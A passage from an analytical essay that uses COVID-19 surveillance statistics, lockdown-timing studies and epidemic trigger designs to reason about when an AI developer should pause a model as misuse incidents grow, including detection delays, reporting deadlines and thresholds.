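The middle count enters twice, which quadruples its variance, so the standard error is

√(40 + 4 · 28 + 20) = 13.1

The estimated second difference is less than a third of its standard error. Even if the true weekly averages were 20, 28 and 40, chance would make the second rise look smaller than the first nearly 40% of the time. If clustering triples the variance, the standard errors grow to 13 for the rise and 23 for the second difference.

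A change in the growth rate is no easier to detect. The rate rose by 0.02 per week between the two intervals, but the standard error of that change was 0.47, larger than the growth rate itself. If the growth rate suddenly doubled, the developer would need about seven times as many incidents, or some 200 a week, for the change to reach twice its standard error. Averaging over more weeks would reduce the noise but delay detection.

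### Cases measured against tests

Baunez, Degoulet and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking the dynamics and allocating tests for COVID-19 in real-time*, proposed an "acceleration index" that avoids second differences. Let p be the number of new cases on the latest day and P the cumulative number, and let d and D be the same figures for tests. The index is

ε = (p / P) ÷ (d / D)

The first bracket is the day's proportional addition to cumulative cases, and the second is the day's proportional addition to cumulative tests. Economists call such a ratio an elasticity. An index of 2 means that a 1% rise in cumulative tests came with a 2% rise in cumulative cases. Rearranging the formula gives

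ε = (p / d) ÷ (P / D)

The measure of acceleration is the share of tests that came back positive on a given day, divided by the average share since the record began. A ratio above 1 counts as acceleration and a ratio below 1 as deceleration.

The researchers applied the index to France between its first two lockdowns, from 13 May to 25 October 2020. It stayed slightly below 1 until about 7 July, then began to climb, passing 1 on 23 July and reaching about 2 in mid-August. After a plateau, it began rising again in early October and reached about 3. The researchers date the resurgence to 7 July, about two weeks before the average share of positive tests began to rise and before the French public health agency first noted a rise in its weekly figure.

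That lead overstates how much earlier an official could have acted. The average share rises exactly when the index is above 1, so the lead is just the time between the day the index stopped falling and the day it rose above 1. On 7 July nobody could have known that the index had just passed its lowest point. An official who waited for it to exceed 1 would have acted on 23 July, the same day as the agency's bulletin.

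### Correcting the reproduction number

In a later paper, Baunez, Degoulet and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting the reproduction number for time-varying tests*, the team used the index to adjust the reproduction number, R. Health agencies often estimate R by dividing today's cases by a weighted average of recent cases, without considering how many tests produced them. The paper relates the two measures as follows:

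ε = R · A / B

Here A is that average of recent cases divided by the average daily cases since the record began. B is today's number of tests divided by the average daily tests over the same period.

In the paper's simplest example, the number of cases is the same in two successive periods, so R is 1. If the number of tests halves, the second period accounts for half of all cases but only a third of all tests, and the index is 1.5. If the number of tests doubles, the index is 0.75. An epidemic can therefore be getting worse or improving even when case counts stay the same.

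Something similar may have happened in France. Between 15 August and 22 September 2020, the team's estimate of R fell from about 1.5 to 1, while the index rose from 1.7 to 1.9. Testing dropped sharply in the second half of September, so some of the apparent improvement in R probably came from finding fewer cases.

The index also failed at times. In July 2020, it crossed 1 later than R did. In July 2021, when the Delta variant caused a new wave, R was well above 1 all month, but the index peaked far below 1. The index compares the latest positive share with the average over the whole record, which by then included much worse periods. In 2021, Baunez and colleagues acknowledged this long memory as a limitation.

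Because of its long memory, the index also has no fixed relation to the speed of growth. If incidents double every 14 days and the number of tests or reviews stays constant, the index is 2.0 after six weeks of records and 3.6 after twelve. The 2023 paper mentions a version that compares both cases and tests with their recent averages instead. With a four-week window, that version would stay at about 1.6 in this example, but Baunez and colleagues did not study its properties.

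Another remedy is to estimate R from data that depend less on testing. *Monitoring the reproductive number of COVID-19 in France* uses confirmed cases, emergency department visits and hospital admissions, and finds the ordinary method effective at detecting changes in transmission. This supports keeping a second incident count based on reports from victims or police.

### Who gets tested

The most serious objection is that people who take a test are not a random sample. Like the share of positive tests, the index can fall when officials widen access to testing, wrongly suggesting deceleration while infections are rising. The index contains no information about who takes a test and why, a limitation acknowledged in the 2021 paper.

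*A comparative analysis of infection and mortality in reassessing Africa's COVID-19 dynamic* (Luchini, Pfauwadel and colleagues, 2026) applies the index to 89 countries and raises the same problem, because many of them tested people with symptoms first and widened access later. The paper found four episodes of acceleration in Africa, with peaks of about 2, much as in several other regions, and concluded that the pandemic had not spared the continent. The index can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right, because it measures change in each region against that region's own past. Two regions can both reach 2 with very different levels of infection. Even with data from whole regions, one African peak of 1.92 had a wide 95% interval, from 1.42 to 2.61.

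### Where France imposed curfews

France imposed night-time curfews on 16 of its 96 mainland départements (roughly counties) on 17 October 2020, extended them to 54 a week later, and began a national lockdown on 30 October. *An Early Assessment of Curfew and Second COVID-19 Lock-down on Virus Propagation* (Baunez, Degoulet and colleagues, 2020) found that the curfews were not necessarily imposed where the index was highest. The government had looked at levels instead: more than 250 cases per 100,000 inhabitants, more than 100 per 100,000 elderly inhabitants, and over 30% of intensive care beds occupied, with occupancy expected to rise.

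The team suspected that curfews would have worked better where acceleration was greatest. But the government had a reasonable argument for looking at levels. A département with few cases can have a very high acceleration index, while one with a lower index may be running out of hospital beds. A developer faces the same choice between a rare kind of misuse that is growing fast and a common one that is already doing more harm.

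The index can fall even while the share of positive tests is rising, so a fall isn't necessarily good news. This happened among people aged 60 and over in the week after the curfews were extended. Their index fell from 3.72 to 2.83 only because the long-run average rose faster than the share of positive tests.

### An index for misuse

For misuse, reviewed sessions replace tests, so the index becomes the percentage rise in cumulative confirmed incidents for each 1% rise in cumulative sessions reviewed. In the invented example below, a developer confirms 20, 28 and 40 incidents in its first three weeks of records, and only the number of sessions reviewed differs between the scenarios.

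| Sessions reviewed in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Incidents per 1,000 sessions | Index in week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000; 100,000; 100,000 | 0.20; 0.28; 0.40 | 1.36 |
| 100,000; 140,000; 200,000 | 0.20; 0.20; 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 100,000; 200,000; 400,000 | 0.20; 0.14; 0.10 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the third week has 40 of the 88 incidents (45%) but only a third of the reviews, so its share of incidents is 1.36 times its share of reviews. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for this ratio is about 1.05 to 1.68, so incidents have probably grown faster than reviews. With three times the variance, the interval widens to about 0.8 to 1.9, which includes 1, so the developer can't be sure.

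The index of 0.80 in the bottom row may be low only because reviewers started with the most suspicious sessions. Suppose the first 100,000 sessions they check each week contain 20, 26 and 36 incidents, and the extra sessions add only 2 in the second week and 4 in the third. The index for those first 100,000 sessions alone is 1.32. A developer should therefore calculate the index separately for each way of selecting sessions, and restart the calculation if it changes the software that scores them.

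The index can also be 1 when misuse is growing rapidly. In the middle row, suppose the developer reviews a random 1% of all sessions, and its traffic grows from 10 million sessions a week to 14 million and then 20 million. The estimated number of incidents on the whole service doubles from 2,000 a week to 4,000, but the index is exactly 1 because the number of sessions reviewed has grown just as fast. To decide whether to pause, the developer should multiply the incident rate in a random sample by total traffic and measure the growth rate of the result. The index is better for checking whether extra reviewing could explain a rise in the raw count.

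Only the developer has the figures for either calculation. It needs weekly totals of sessions and of reviews, the reason for each review (random selection, an automated flag or a follow-up search), the date each confirmed incident took place, and a record of changes to its detectors.

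## The delay between an incident and the effect of a response

The argument's fourth premise is that, after the signal, the developer has enough time to notice the growth, decide, and pause before most of the harm has happened. Misuse keeps growing during this delay, so the delay has to be judged against the doubling time. For COVID-19, researchers have measured most of the delays, and a public inquiry has examined what difference one week made in March 2020.

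### From infection to visible effect

In March 2020, a new infection in Britain took more than two weeks to appear in the data available to scientists modelling the epidemic. Pellis and colleagues estimated that symptoms began about five days after infection, and that British patients reached hospital about five days later. From 13 March, people with symptoms had to isolate at home and could get a test only if they later needed hospital care. The data then took 5 to 7 days to reach the modellers, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2024), the record of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) meeting on 13 March 2020.

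| Step | Time in Britain, March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | About 5 days |
| Symptoms to hospital and a test | About 5 days |
| Test to the modellers' data | 5 to 7 days |
| Distancing advice (16 March) to lockdown (23 March) | 7 days |
| A measure to its visible effect on confirmed cases | About 9 days |
| A measure to its visible effect on intensive care admissions | 2 to 3 weeks |

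Pellis and colleagues found that the average time from infection to hospital was at least nine days everywhere they examined except Singapore. At the European growth rate, cases could double three times in nine days. Britain and Italy fitted this pattern. After the British government told people with symptoms to isolate, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days and rose roughly eightfold. Italian cases followed much the same course after the government closed schools nationwide on 5 March.

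That eightfold rise doesn't mean the measures failed. Even if a lockdown stopped all transmission overnight, hospitals would keep finding people who had been infected earlier. In practice, some transmission continues because people still infect others in their household. In Hubei, reported cases peaked about two weeks after the lockdown.

### The overshoot factor

Over a delay of D days, exponential growth multiplies incidence by exp(rD). Since r is ln 2 divided by the doubling time,

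overshoot factor = 2^(D / doubling time)

| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Every 5 days | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 days | 8.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 14 days | 25 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 21 days | 128 | 18 | 2.8 |

A government that expects a five-day doubling time and a two-week delay will prepare for a sevenfold rise. If cases are really doubling every three days, it will face a 25-fold rise.

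The factor also determines the share of harm that occurs during the delay. Once exponential growth has gone on for a while, the cumulative count grows at the same rate as incidence. A factor of 7 therefore means that six-sevenths of all cases by the end of the delay occurred during it, and a factor of 25 means that 96% did.

### Britain in March 2020

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths by 12 March 2020. He thought people had been unable to grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large. Five days later the case total was 1,950, according to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020). These totals imply a doubling time of 2.9 days, whereas a five-day doubling time would have produced a total of only 1,180.

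On 18 March, SAGE still considered a doubling time of 5 to 7 days reasonable. The same minutes record that British cases were growing at about the same rate as Italy's. Pellis and colleagues later found that Italy's cases had been doubling every three to four days. Two running totals five days apart are weak evidence, particularly while testing capacity is changing, but they were a reason to doubt the 5-to-7-day estimate.

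SAGE revised its assumption within days. On 20 March, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), a statement by SAGE's modelling subgroup, put the doubling time of intensive care cases at 3 to 5 days. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) narrowed this to 3 to 4 days on 23 March, the day the government announced the lockdown. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the doubling time in mid-March had probably been between 3.7 and 4.2 days. Over two weeks, Ferguson's range gives an overshoot factor of 10 to 14, compared with 4 to 7 under SAGE's earlier assumption.

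The slow estimate also made the existing epidemic look smaller than it was. If the newest data described infections from 16 days earlier, the number of new infections a day had since grown 9-fold with a five-day doubling time, or 40-fold with a three-day doubling time. SAGE had already concluded on 13 March that the lag in the data was hiding cases.

Ferguson blamed part of the delay on the advisers' insistence on comparable estimates from several independent groups. Agreement between sources makes an estimate more trustworthy, but at a four-day doubling time, infections rise by about 70% during a three-day wait for a second team. A developer could shorten this wait by having two analysts estimate growth every week, instead of commissioning a second estimate once the first looks alarming.

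The government also had no time to find out whether its advice of 16 March was working. SAGE warned on 18 March that reliable data on the effects would take two to three weeks, too late to guide further decisions, and that if more restrictions were needed, it would be better to impose them early. SPI-M-O expected London to run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month even if new measures began that day. The lockdown came seven days after the advice, normally too soon for even confirmed cases to show an effect. In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report*, the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, argued that giving the same advice earlier would at least have left time to measure its effect. A developer that wants to try bans or a patch before a pause likewise needs to start early enough to see the results.

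### How much difference a week made

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the lockdown came a week late. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* still rejects the criticism that the UK's four governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March 2020. It argues that their earlier failure to act had left them no acceptable alternative by then.

The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 fewer deaths in England comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021). They used English data to fit a detailed model of transmission in the community, hospitals and care homes, then changed the lockdown date in the model.

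| Lockdown date in the model | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 (15,900–38,400) |
| Actual date | 48,600 |
| One week later | 132,800 (91,900–180,700) |

The interval for the earlier date means that the week's delay could have caused between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. The Inquiry's executive summary left out this range and stated that modelling had "established" the reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (February 2026) points out that this wording overstated the certainty. It adds that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, as Ferguson had confirmed. The 23,000 deaths are therefore the estimated effect of starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week late.

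The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded that "established" was too definitive, but maintained in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence rather than on one model.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled starting both sets of English measures a week earlier and estimated 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths. The time in lockdown needed to reach the same low level of new cases fell from 69 days to 35. Starting two weeks earlier prevented 93% of cases in the model. Both percentages are almost exactly what the overshoot formula gives for a doubling time of about 3.6 days. This agreement does not independently confirm the formula, because the study assumes that cases would have followed the same kind of curve from an earlier starting point.

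Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated that imposing the same controls a week earlier in the United States would have prevented 62% of reported COVID-19 infections (95% interval 55–68%) and 55% of reported deaths (46–62%). *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' summary of their work, gives the shift in timing less precisely, as one to two weeks. A 62% reduction from acting one week earlier corresponds to a doubling time of five days.

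With Ferguson's doubling times, a week's delay more than triples infections, so removing it should prevent about 70% of them. Knock's estimated reduction in deaths is smaller, at 48%. One likely reason is that infections in care homes, which accounted for over a quarter of deaths, kept rising after the lockdown began.

### Infections may have fallen before the lockdown

Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, disputes that the lockdown caused infections to start falling. Wood worked backwards from deaths, which are recorded more consistently than confirmed cases, to estimate a smooth curve of daily fatal infections. Studies of fatal cases put the average time from first symptoms to death at about 18 to 20 days, on top of the five or six days between infection and symptoms. By Wood's estimate, fatal infections were already falling substantially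 before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they peaked only a day or two later than in Britain.

An influential analysis by Flaxman and colleagues found the opposite, that infections rose until the eve of lockdown. The two analyses used similar estimates of the time from infection to death but made different assumptions about R, the reproduction number. In Flaxman's model, R could change only on the dates of government measures, a few large changes were treated as more likely than several small ones, and R stayed constant during lockdown. When Wood let R vary smoothly in the same model, R fell below 1 before the lockdown. In Knock's model, too, the trend in transmission can change only on the dates of important policy changes.

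Wood's result assumes that a constant share of infections were fatal, but hospital care was improving, which could move the estimated peak later by up to a day. Patients who caught the virus in hospital could shift the estimate in either direction. Wood accepts that the lockdown reduced transmission further.

*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) explains why the lockdown would look decisive even if it wasn't. A government imposes its most drastic measure last, and only while the figures are still rising, so the decline will appear to follow the lockdown whatever caused it. A pause that a developer adopts as a last resort would look decisive for the same reason, even if it wasn't.

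Even if Wood is right, there is still a case for acting earlier. If the advice of 16 March was enough to make infections fall, giving it on 9 March would also have saved many lives, and the figure of 23,000 deaths is based on moving both the advice and the lockdown earlier. Wood and the Inquiry disagree mainly about whether the lockdown was still necessary on 23 March. The Inquiry holds that it was, while Wood's estimates suggest that infections would have continued to fall without it.

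Nobody could have settled this at the time, because Wood's method needs several more weeks of data on deaths. Wood proposes random testing, which could have shown sooner whether the first measures were working. A developer has a further reason to sample its own traffic at random, because bans may already have reduced misuse while the count of completed investigations is still rising.

### When acting early does not help

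*Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (Britton and Leskelä, 2022) found that starting a lockdown too early was about as bad as starting it too late in a simulated epidemic. The epidemic had a basic reproduction number of 3 and began with 1,000 infectious people in a population of 10 million. Without restrictions, 94% of the population eventually caught the disease. A single 20-day lockdown that cut transmission by 75% reduced this to 76% if it began on day 23.6, the best possible date.

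A longer lockdown could do worse than a shorter one. When the researchers started the lockdown a week before the best date and kept the end date the same, 91% of people caught the disease. The longer lockdown protected so many people at first that most were still susceptible when it ended, and a large second wave followed.

This result depends on a fixed budget for restrictions, lasting immunity after infection, no vaccine, and no chance of eliminating the disease. Britton and Leskelä acknowledge that a vaccine expected soon, or a willingness to keep restrictions long-term, could change the best strategy. The estimates of deaths prevented in England cover only the first wave. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which earlier autumn restrictions might have prevented.

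An early pause can't backfire in the way an early lockdown can, because misusers don't become immune by misusing a model. But pausing early isn't automatically better than pausing late. Suppose a four-week pause stops all misuse, which then resumes at its previous level and grows as before. The pause delays all later incidents by four weeks, so at any date after the pause, the total number of incidents is the same whether the developer paused early or late. Pausing early prevents more harm only if something lasting changes during the pause, such as the repair of a safeguard, which plays the role of a vaccine.

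### From an act of misuse to a response

For AI misuse, the steps between the act and the effect of a response are detection, attribution, disclosure and a decision, in that order. Attribution means linking the accounts involved to one operation and, if possible, to a known group.

Anthropic's disclosure of an espionage campaign gives dates for part of this chain. The company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days. It banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic published the case on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. It did not say when the group had started, so the delay before detection is unknown.

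That first delay can be long. In August 2025, Anthropic described another Chinese actor that had used Claude against Vietnamese infrastructure during a nine-month campaign. Such cases tend to be the hardest for detectors to spot, so they aren't a guide to the typical delay. A developer can measure the typical delay from its own records by comparing the date of the first harmful request in each confirmed incident with the date a detector or investigator noticed the incident. However, the records leave out incidents that nobody has found yet, which probably include many of those that take longest to detect.

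The delay to use depends on whether the developer counts accounts or operations. It can record an account as soon as a reviewer confirms the misuse. To count operations, it has to wait until investigators have linked the accounts, because otherwise one campaign may appear as a dozen incidents. To measure growth, the developer doesn't need to know whether a foreign government was responsible, though that may affect how serious the incident looks.

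Suppose misuse starts at 10 incidents a week and doubles every 14 days. The developer needs five weeks of data, ending with a week of 40 incidents, to be fairly sure that misuse is growing. Suppose also that detecting incidents takes 5 days, investigating them takes 10, and estimating growth and deciding takes 6. The pause then begins 21 days after the week of 40 incidents, when misuse has reached about 113 incidents a week. Without a pause, 2,161 incidents would occur over 13 weeks, and 362 of them have occurred by the time the pause begins. The other 83% would still be to come, so the fourth premise holds comfortably in this example.

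If misuse grew faster, the same 21-day delay would allow a much larger increase. Incidents would rise from 40 a week to 320 if they doubled weekly, and to 5,120 if they doubled every three days. The developer could act sooner by accepting weaker evidence of growth, but this would cause more false alarms.

A developer can cut off access to a model it hosts within hours of deciding to pause it. The incident count will take longer to reflect the pause if the developer records incidents by the date it confirms them, because investigators will still be working through earlier cases. With a 15-day delay from act to confirmation, the count could keep rising for about two weeks after the pause began. Counting by the date of the act avoids this. Some harm will also continue after the pause, since a thief who already has stolen data no longer needs the model to sell it.

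### Legal reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules limit how long a developer may wait before reporting a serious incident to the authorities. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. The last column of the table below assumes that misuse doubles every 14 days.

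| Rule | Deadline | Growth before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 5% |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 10% |
| New York | 72 hours | 16% |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 28% |
| EU code, death | 10 days | 64% |
| EU code, other serious harm, such as to health | 15 days | 110% |
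| California, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 110% |

Even the longest deadline allows only a little more than one doubling at this pace. But each deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident or recognises its model's part in it, so none limits the time before detection. The rules also cover only serious events, as California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident shows, so a developer could meet every deadline while hundreds of smaller frauds went unreported.

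### What developers and outsiders can see

A developer that hosts its model can see the requests, answers and account involved in a misuse operation while it is under way. If it keeps its logs, it can also run a new detector over old sessions and assign the incidents it finds to the weeks in which they occurred. Epidemiologists can rarely do anything similar, because they would need stored samples from people who weren't tested at the time. But a request for code may look harmless until a victim reports what the code did, and a developer that releases its model's weights has no log of what people do with them.

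Victims and the police see the damage but usually can't tell which model the attacker used, if any. The public sees even less. California keeps incident reports confidential and plans to publish only an anonymised annual summary, beginning in 2027. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covered some operations the company had disrupted as far back as December 2025, about nine months before publication.

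In the example of misuse that doubles every 14 days, suppose outsiders learned of each incident two months after detection, as they did with the espionage campaign. By the time they learned of the week with 40 incidents, there would be about 950 a week. To judge in time whether a pause was needed, a regulator or researcher would have to see the developer's weekly counts directly.

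## The trigger agreed in advance

If a developer starts debating a pause only once misuse is doubling, the debate further delays the pause. A trigger is a measured condition, fixed beforehand, that sets off an agreed action. Setting one in advance lets the developer have most of the debate at a calmer time and makes an inconvenient incident count harder to explain away. In 2020, epidemiologists designed several such triggers for restrictions. Each had to specify a quantity to watch, a level at which restrictions would start, and a rule for ending them.

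### Three epidemic triggers

*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) presents a trigger designed for the area around Austin, Texas, at the request of local leaders. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, Imperial College London, 2020), known as Report 9, simulates triggers for Britain. Israel's government scored each town under a "traffic light" plan. The Times of Israel's *What's the 'traffic light' plan?* lists the components of the score, including growth, and The Media Line's *Israel's Corona 'Czar' Gets Green Light for 'Traffic Light' Anti-COVID Plan* gives the cutoffs.

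| Trigger | Quantity | When restrictions start | When they end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Daily COVID-19 hospital admissions, averaged over seven days | Above 80 until 30 September 2020, above 215 after that | Admissions fall below the trigger and COVID-19 patients fill less than 60% of the available beds |
| Report 9 | New intensive care cases in Britain per week | Above a chosen level, from 60 to 400 | Cases fall to a quarter of that level |
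| Israel | A score from 0 to 10, based on new cases, the share of positive tests and the growth in new patients | Strictest rules at 7.5 or more | The score is lower at a later two-weekly review |

The Austin and Imperial teams both used hospital data because changes in testing distorted ordinary case counts, but hospital data gave a slower signal. In *Timing and Triggering of NPIs*, a paper for the British government's scientific advisers, the Imperial College London team expected intensive care admissions to peak one to two weeks later than cases detected by family doctors. But the doctors' reports covered too few places to trigger local measures.

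In simulations, the Austin trigger kept hospitals within capacity with an average of 135 days of lockdown up to September 2021. A permanent lockdown would have lasted 555 days, while lifting restrictions for good in May 2020 would have pushed demand 80% above capacity. An arbitrary trigger of 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have added more than 150 days of lockdown. The best threshold depended on how well the city shielded vulnerable people. When Duque and colleagues lowered the assumed effectiveness of shielding from 95% to 80%, the initial trigger fell from 80 admissions to 30 and the lockdown lengthened to 346 days.

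This trigger was meant to protect hospitals rather than minimise deaths. The simulations averaged 2,929 deaths with it, compared with 81 under a permanent lockdown. A developer that bases its trigger on how many incidents its investigators can handle similarly accepts the harm that occurs below that limit.

Austin's actual alert system had four stages instead of two, as Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures*. In their analysis of October 2020, the city would move to stricter stages when average daily admissions passed 10, 20 and 120, and stay in each stage for at least two weeks. In the median simulation, the strictest stage lasted 14 days, compared with 65 days in a two-stage system. The team also tested other rules on Austin's epidemic. A French rule based on the share of intensive care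 beds in use had a 38% chance of letting demand exceed capacity. A Harvard rule based on new cases almost never let this happen, but it kept the city in the strictest stage for 42 days.

Later that October, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, and the team concluded that the two strictest stages should start earlier. The city held back the announcement until admissions began to rise, for fear of undermining public trust. It entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of intensive care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. Nobody can know what would have happened without the system, but the old trigger would have come too late for the reduced capacity. A developer should likewise be able to revise its trigger when its capacity changes. However, the advance agreement is worth little if the developer can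 raise the threshold while incidents are climbing towards it.

Report 9 shows the downside of a high threshold. The table gives its results for Britain over two years, assuming a basic reproduction number of 2.4 and the use of every measure the report considered.

| Weekly intensive care cases that start restrictions | Deaths | Peak intensive care beds | Share of time under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
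| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Raising the threshold from 100 to 400 tripled deaths but reduced the share of time under restrictions by only six percentage points. The rule for ending restrictions mattered less. With a threshold of 100, ending restrictions when cases fell to three-quarters of that level instead of a quarter raised deaths from 13,000 to 16,000. Because hospital data lagged two to three weeks behind any intervention, Ferguson and colleagues advised Britain to act before intensive care admissions passed 200 a week.

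Israel's plan had little time to work. According to *COVID-19 Resurgence*, it began on 6 September 2020, and four days later Israel had the highest infection rate per person in the world. A second national lockdown began within two weeks of the plan's launch. *The role of models as a decision-making support tool* reports that this lockdown ended on 17 October except in "red" cities, so the score later helped decide where restrictions would stay. The plan may have worked better for easing restrictions than for stopping a surge already under way. Reviewing scores every two weeks was also slow for a fast-growing outbreak, since cases that double weekly would quadruple between reviews.

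### Delayed data and low triggers

*Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching* (Bin, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) simulated a lockdown that started when 0.2% of the population was infected and ended when the figure fell below 0.1%. With up-to-date information, infections moved back and forth between the two levels. With data two weeks old, the same rule produced repeated waves in which 3–5% of the population was infected, which is 15 to 25 times the starting threshold, or about four doublings.

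Bin and colleagues concluded that governments should not rely on thresholds. They proposed a fixed weekly schedule, such as one working day followed by six days of lockdown, which officials would adjust slowly using averaged data. But their simulation is better evidence against thresholds that ignore delay than against thresholds in general. The triggers in Report 9 also relied on delayed data, yet kept intensive care demand within capacity when the level that triggered restrictions was low enough. A fixed schedule makes little sense for misuse, because someone blocked one day can wait for the next day of access.

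*Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening* (Svoboda, Tkadlec and colleagues, 2020) compared two lockdown triggers in a simulated town of 20,000 people and 56 hospital beds. The low trigger started the lockdown once more than 3 people were critically ill, and the high trigger once more than 12 were. The low trigger consistently led to smaller peaks. When the lockdown was moderate, the high trigger was too high even though 12 patients would fill only about a fifth of the beds, because many more people had already caught the disease and would need a bed later.

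A low trigger didn't always shorten the time in lockdown. It lengthened it when the lockdown was moderate and the town reopened after only a week below the threshold. Waiting 70 days before reopening reduced the total days of restrictions, because the disease often died out in the meantime. This may be why Svoboda and colleagues favoured low triggers more than Duque's team, whose larger city relied partly on growing immunity to end its epidemic. A developer can't rely on either effect with misusers. It should end a pause when the failed safeguard has been repaired, not just when the count falls, because the count will fall anyway while the model is unavailable.

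A trigger can also use growth alone. *Effect of lockdown interventions to control the COVID-19 epidemic in India* (Sharma, Arya and colleagues, 2020) simulates such a trigger in the state of Maharashtra. A district locks down when its reproduction number rises above 1 and reopens only when the number falls below 0.5. The gap between the two levels keeps a district from switching in and out of lockdown with every small change. But like the French acceleration index, a pure growth rule doesn't measure how many people are ill.

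The paper also tested a rule based on the infected share of the population, with a threshold of 0.175%. The model represented the state's 35 districts with only 19,943 simulated people, about 570 per district, so one infection was enough to reach the threshold in a district of average size. The simulations show that a computer can apply both rules, but they don't establish which is better.

### A misuse threshold

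A developer can combine the level of misuse with its growth by working backwards from the highest number of incidents it is willing to accept. Suppose the latest data show A incidents a week, and D days will pass between those incidents and the moment a pause takes effect. If growth continues, the weekly number will by then be A multiplied by the overshoot factor, 2^(D / doubling time). To stay at or below a ceiling L, the developer has to act when incidents reach

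threshold = L · 2^(−D / doubling time)

With a ceiling of 200 incidents a week, the thresholds are as follows.

| Doubling time | 28-day delay | 14-day delay | 7-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 100 | 141 | 168 |
| 14 days | 50 | 100 | 141 |
| 7 days | About 12 | 50 | 100 |

A threshold of 12 incidents a week would be useless for a developer that normally records 10. Even if incidents were independent and misuse were steady, chance would produce a count of 12 or more in about 30% of weeks. By the time the developer had measured a doubling time of seven days, it would be well past the threshold. The remedy is to shorten the delay, because a developer that could pause within 14 days instead of 28 could wait until there were 50 incidents a week.

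Uncertainty in the growth rate also makes the threshold uncertain. In the earlier example of misuse that doubles every 14 days, five weeks of data ended with 40 incidents and gave a 95% interval of 10 to 24 days for the doubling time. With a 28-day delay, the threshold could therefore be anywhere from 29 to 89. The central estimate gives 50, which incidents would reach in four or five days. At the fast end of the interval, the pause is already overdue, while at the slow end the developer has several more weeks. A written rule should specify which estimate to use, so that staff can't switch to another if they dislike the result.

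Setting the ceiling requires judgement. Hospital beds provide a natural limit, because patients are more likely to die once the beds run out. The number of cases investigators can handle is a weaker equivalent, since fraud victims lose money whether or not an investigator is free. A developer could instead base the ceiling on how much harm it will tolerate, perhaps with lower ceilings for more serious kinds of misuse.

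If the ceiling does come from investigators' capacity, the trigger must be well below it. In Austria in autumn 2020, contact tracing reached its limit while infections were rising. Budanur and Hof (2022) found in *An autonomous compartmental model for accelerating epidemics* that a growing share of infections then went undetected, which sped up the epidemic and led standard models to underestimate its reproduction number. A developer's count stops rising once its investigators are fully occupied, so a growing backlog of unreviewed alerts should itself be a reason to act.

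### Limiting false alarms

A developer that tests for growth every week gives chance many opportunities to cause a false alarm. If misuse is steady and each weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 52 independent tests is

1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

Weekly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. Consecutive tests share some data, so they are not fully independent, but repeated testing still raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per test. It would then have to wait for stronger evidence before acting on real growth.

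Health agencies often use a method from factory quality control called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up moderately high counts over several weeks. After each week, the developer calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's incidents − k)

where k is an allowance somewhat above the normal weekly count. The sum stays near zero while misuse is normal and rises when incidents repeatedly exceed the allowance. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a limit, h.

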